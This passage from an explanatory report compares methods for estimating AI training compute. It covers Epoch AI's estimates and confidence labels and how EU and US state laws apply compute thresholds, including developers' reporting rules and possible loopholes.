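With a default of 15%, the two estimates would have agreed within a factor of 1.5 for all three mixture-of-experts models. But that rate was chosen with the results already known, and it is based on only three models.

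Beam's report also accounts for the lost capacity. MFU was 21% when training ran steadily but averaged 18%, because the run was slow for a while after each of 103 restarts. Only 77% of the time went into steps that the final model kept. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, the utilization that the count implies. An outsider who applied the 21% to the full 21.9 days would get 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.6 times the count. So even an accurate, first-hand utilization figure can lead to a large overestimate if it leaves out lost time.

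The comparison is better at catching large mistakes than small ones. Counting all of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require an impossible chip utilization of about 300%. The same mistake with EngGPT2 would imply 91% utilization, which is theoretically possible but far above what developers report.

### Objections to the finding

The most obvious weakness is that the sample is small and comes only from developers who disclosed a lot. OpenAI published five pairs, and Sevilla and colleagues had "a few" more. Secretive developers may run their chips differently. They have a strong financial reason to keep utilization high, but so did Reflection, and its utilization was 14%.

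The true total is also unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods only approximate the number of operations performed, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect it. But when the 2022 report came out, one reader guessed that its estimates were almost certainly right to within a factor of 10, and probably to within a factor of 2.

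That reader saw two main sources of error, one of which was mixture-of-experts models. Sevilla and colleagues accepted this as a caveat to investigate. People making these estimates have since dealt with it by counting only active parameters, and the tests above suggest that the hardware-time estimate is now the less reliable of the two for these models.

The other was custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, whose utilization outsiders know less about. The researchers replied that the formula stays the same and the difficulty, as with any chip, is finding the right utilization. Another reader suggested calibrating the method on MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests with a fixed model and dataset, so that anyone can calculate the utilization. One of the researchers had already collected the results and hoped someone would analyse them. But manufacturers use these tests to show off their hardware,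 so the results probably overstate the utilization of an ordinary training run.

### Training stages that both estimates miss

Two estimates can agree closely and still both be too low if they leave out the same stage of training. For EngGPT2, leaving out the stages after pre-training would make little difference. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report figures for these stages separately, and together they add only 3% to the total.

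The compute used to generate synthetic data is easier to miss. Trinity's training data drew on more than 8 trillion tokens generated by other models, and its token count and 33 days of pre-training both exclude the compute used to generate them. *It's All Training* reports this compute for a much smaller dataset, whose final version took 6,145 H100-hours to produce, or about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at an assumed 20% utilization. That is about half the compute of the 3-billion-parameter model in the table.

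Beam has the largest gap of this kind. After pre-training, Reflection spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, using about 10,500 chips. This took more than twice the chip-time of pre-training. Most of the chips generated the model's attempts, and only one in five or six did the training itself. Even at 5% utilization, the stage would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as pre-training. How much of that counts as training compute depends on whether the definition includes generating the attempts.

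## How the estimates are used in Epoch's database and in law

### How a model gets its figure

If a developer publishes a training compute figure, Epoch AI enters it in its database. Otherwise, Epoch counts the operations if it has the inputs. If it lacks those inputs, it makes a hardware-time estimate, and if it knows too little for either method, it uses benchmark scores.

Epoch AI often knows too little about the largest models to use either method. By mid-2025 it had listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came from the developer. Epoch counted operations for seven models, none of them made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It used hardware and training time for GPT-4 and for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3. The other figures come from benchmark scores, training costs, developers' remarks or a mixture of these, and eight models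 have no figure at all. Outsiders therefore don't have estimates from both methods to compare for most models on the list.

Epoch infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for the known models, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. Because algorithms keep improving, a newer model can reach the same score with less compute, so Epoch compared only with models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It didn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which spend extra compute while answering.

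Epoch tested the method by leaving out known models and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. In two of the seven tests that Epoch lists, the method put a model above 10²⁵ FLOP when its known value was below. It gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴. The known values can also be estimates. For example, the value for the largest Llama, 3.8 × 10²⁵, is an operation count.

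### How sure Epoch is

Each entry in the database has a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. The last column of the table converts each interval into time, assuming that the largest training runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year.

| Label | True value is within a factor of | Typical case | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
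| Confident | 3 | Developer reported the figure, or only utilization is unknown | 8 to 10 months |
| Likely | 10 | Number format is also unknown, as with MedBERT | 17 to 20 months |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves guesses | 26 to 30 months |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. With this rating, Epoch can't be sure that GPT-4's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. In its list of the largest models, Epoch uses different labels and classes the same estimate as "low-precision", the middle of three grades. A label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so a poor rating doesn't always mean that the compute estimate is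 poor.

The Confident label may overstate the accuracy of estimates for some recent models. Epoch applies it when utilization is the only unknown, because language models typically reach 30% to 50%. Trinity Large reached about 10%, so a hardware-time estimate that assumed 40% would be 4 times its operation count, which is outside the label's 90% interval. Some estimates should fall outside a 90% interval, but all three mixture-of-experts models tested earlier had utilization below the typical range.

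Epoch's confidence ratings for its estimates of the leading 2025 models vary widely. It lists Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (high-precision), GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ (low-precision) and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes the claim in its title without giving exact numbers for either model. In 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may have trained larger models since then without disclosing enough for anyone to tell.

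### Why trends survive the errors

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a second 2022 paper by the same six people who wrote that year's report, used estimates like these to study 123 systems. It found that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010, which is 4-fold growth a year. At 4- to 5-fold growth a year, a 1.7-fold difference between two estimates equals four to five months of growth.

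A growth rate is less sensitive to error than any single estimate. If every estimate were 1.7 times too high, the trend line would move up but the growth rate would stay the same. Random errors partly cancel out. The growth rate changes only if the errors drift over time, for example because utilization rises while the estimators keep assuming 30%.

Epoch AI later split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. For models with all three figures, their product grew 4.27-fold a year, which was not statistically different from the 4.17-fold growth in recorded training compute. Epoch left out utilization because it had data for only 22 models, in which utilization appeared to rise about 1.1-fold a year. The check isn't fully independent, because some of the recorded compute figures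 were calculated from hardware and training time and would match the hardware trend automatically.

### The thresholds

An error in a compute estimate that hardly affects a trend can still decide whether a law applies to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained the power to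 issue fines in August 2026.

Three US states use 10²⁶ operations:

- **California** passed SB 53 in September 2025. Its threshold, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.
- **New York** amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the date it takes effect. The original also required that a model cost more than $100 million in compute, and it covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both provisions.
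- **Illinois** has a law, SB 315, that takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the compute estimate isn't the only test.

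Many models are close enough to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for estimation error to matter. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on the mid-2025 list, eight are below 1.7 × 10²⁵, so their true compute could be under the threshold if the figures are off by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably under the threshold but might be over it. Fewer models are near 10²⁶ so far, but Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds above it by 2030.

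### Did the 2022 finding shape the law?

The Commission took advice on its guidelines from a pool of experts run by its Joint Research Centre. Heim and Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2022 report, also wrote the pool's study of compute thresholds with Erben and Negele. The study and the guidelines use the same two methods, and the study cites the 2022 comparison. Erben and colleagues write that the two estimates differ by a factor of 2 at most, whereas Heim, Sevilla and their co-authors had written in 2022 only that they "tend to be" that close.

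None of this shows that the agreement between the methods led anyone to choose a threshold. The expert pool began work in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force with its 10²⁵ threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the American figure matches the one in President Biden's now-defunct Executive Order 14110. The Commission based the 10²³ criterion on the compute typically used for models with about a billion parameters.

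### The Commission's instructions

The European Commission gives developers both formulas in the annex to its guidelines. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

That is a much tighter margin than a factor of 1.7. A developer that assumed 30% utilization would stay within it only if the true rate was between 21% and 39%. Estimates for all three mixture-of-experts models in the earlier comparison would have fallen outside it. Developers can estimate more accurately than outsiders because they have their own logs and know their architecture. But they may have to estimate before training ends, which is one reason the Commission gives for allowing a margin.

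The annex estimates compute for eight unnamed models, six by counting operations and two from hardware time, but doesn't use both methods on any of them. A comparison would have been useful for Model H, a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens, Model H would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, and no other model in the annex used more than 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, Model H would have needed 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the Commission's estimate, and utilization would have been 16%. The chip-hours may also include work other than ordinary training.

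Model B, an image generator, is just above the 10²³ threshold under the same assumption of 50%. At 30%, its estimate would be 6.5 × 10²², which is below the threshold.

The advice on when the shortcut is safe also contains a mistake. According to a footnote, attention between tokens is negligible if a model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the tokens in its context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters, so every modern language model would meet the condition. The test should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, a context that long can more than triple the compute.

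### Checking what developers declare

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-time estimate for regulation, although Epoch prefers operation counting. A developer can measure the utilization that an outsider has to guess. The hardware-time method also works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design and data, which developers guard more closely. However, it can't separate different tasks running on the same chip, so if a law excludes particular techniques from the total, only operation counting can leave them out.

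The study also proposes using the two methods to check each other. A developer would report both estimates, and a regulator would treat an implausible gap, such as more than a factor of 10, as evidence of non-compliance. The tolerance is wide because honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. But it would let a developer whose run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP declare a count of 8 × 10²⁴, below a threshold of 10²⁵, because the gap would be only a factor of 5.

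A dishonest or mistaken developer could also produce two estimates that match. Erben and colleagues want developers to document their model FLOP utilization, but that figure is calculated from the operation count, so an error in the count would affect both estimates. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's own numbers can't detect fraud. One remedy they suggest is a further estimate that infers chip-hours from energy use.

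Cloud companies' billing records could be better evidence, since they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on training compute that doesn't depend on the developer's word. However, a developer can split a run between several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators would need help from other governments.

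### What to count

Even when the two methods agree on how much compute a run took, they don't determine which runs count toward the total. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission wants developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of separate reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, they can also leave out the compute that went into the teacher.

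Erben and colleagues had recommended a narrower rule, under which compute counts if it directly changes the parameters of the final model. They would leave out most synthetic data, partly because another developer could reuse it and partly because auditors can hardly tell where it came from. They say their approach agrees with much of the guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that technical ambiguities let developers game a threshold. They propose seven principles for accounting standards that would make this harder without discouraging work that reduces risk.

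Distillation could be a loophole, because a developer can use most of the compute to train a teacher model and then release a student model that is under the threshold. In Illinois, the student wouldn't count as a frontier model, but the developer may still be covered, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, and the teacher may be one.

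Reinforcement learning alone can determine whether a model crosses the EU threshold. Beam's pre-training and reinforcement learning together used about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, if reinforcement learning ran at 5% utilization and every chip counts. At 12% utilization, the total would be slightly over. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so specialists don't have a settled figure. Beam would stay under the threshold in either case if the rule counted only the chips doing the training, and not those generating the model's attempts.

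Counting experiments and failed runs would make the biggest difference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These shares would be somewhat higher if measured in FLOP instead of money, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. There is a reasonable case for leaving out experiments and failed runs, since their results can benefit many models and their compute is hard to assign to one.

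### Whether compute is the right test

In an article written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably gave a better model. Training a model to reason now gives larger gains per FLOP. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch thinks o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, though o1 also used more compute on each answer. Access to tools such as web search can improve a model further without any training.

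Epoch's own figures have the same weakness. They add up the compute for pre-training and post-training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is an unusually high share.

Epoch nevertheless sees a use for thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the measure is comparable between companies. Erben and colleagues similarly argue for using a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and leaving the judgement of risk to other tests. An error of a factor of 2 is tolerable for that purpose, but with compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year, the threshold would have to double about every six months to keep picking out the same number of models.
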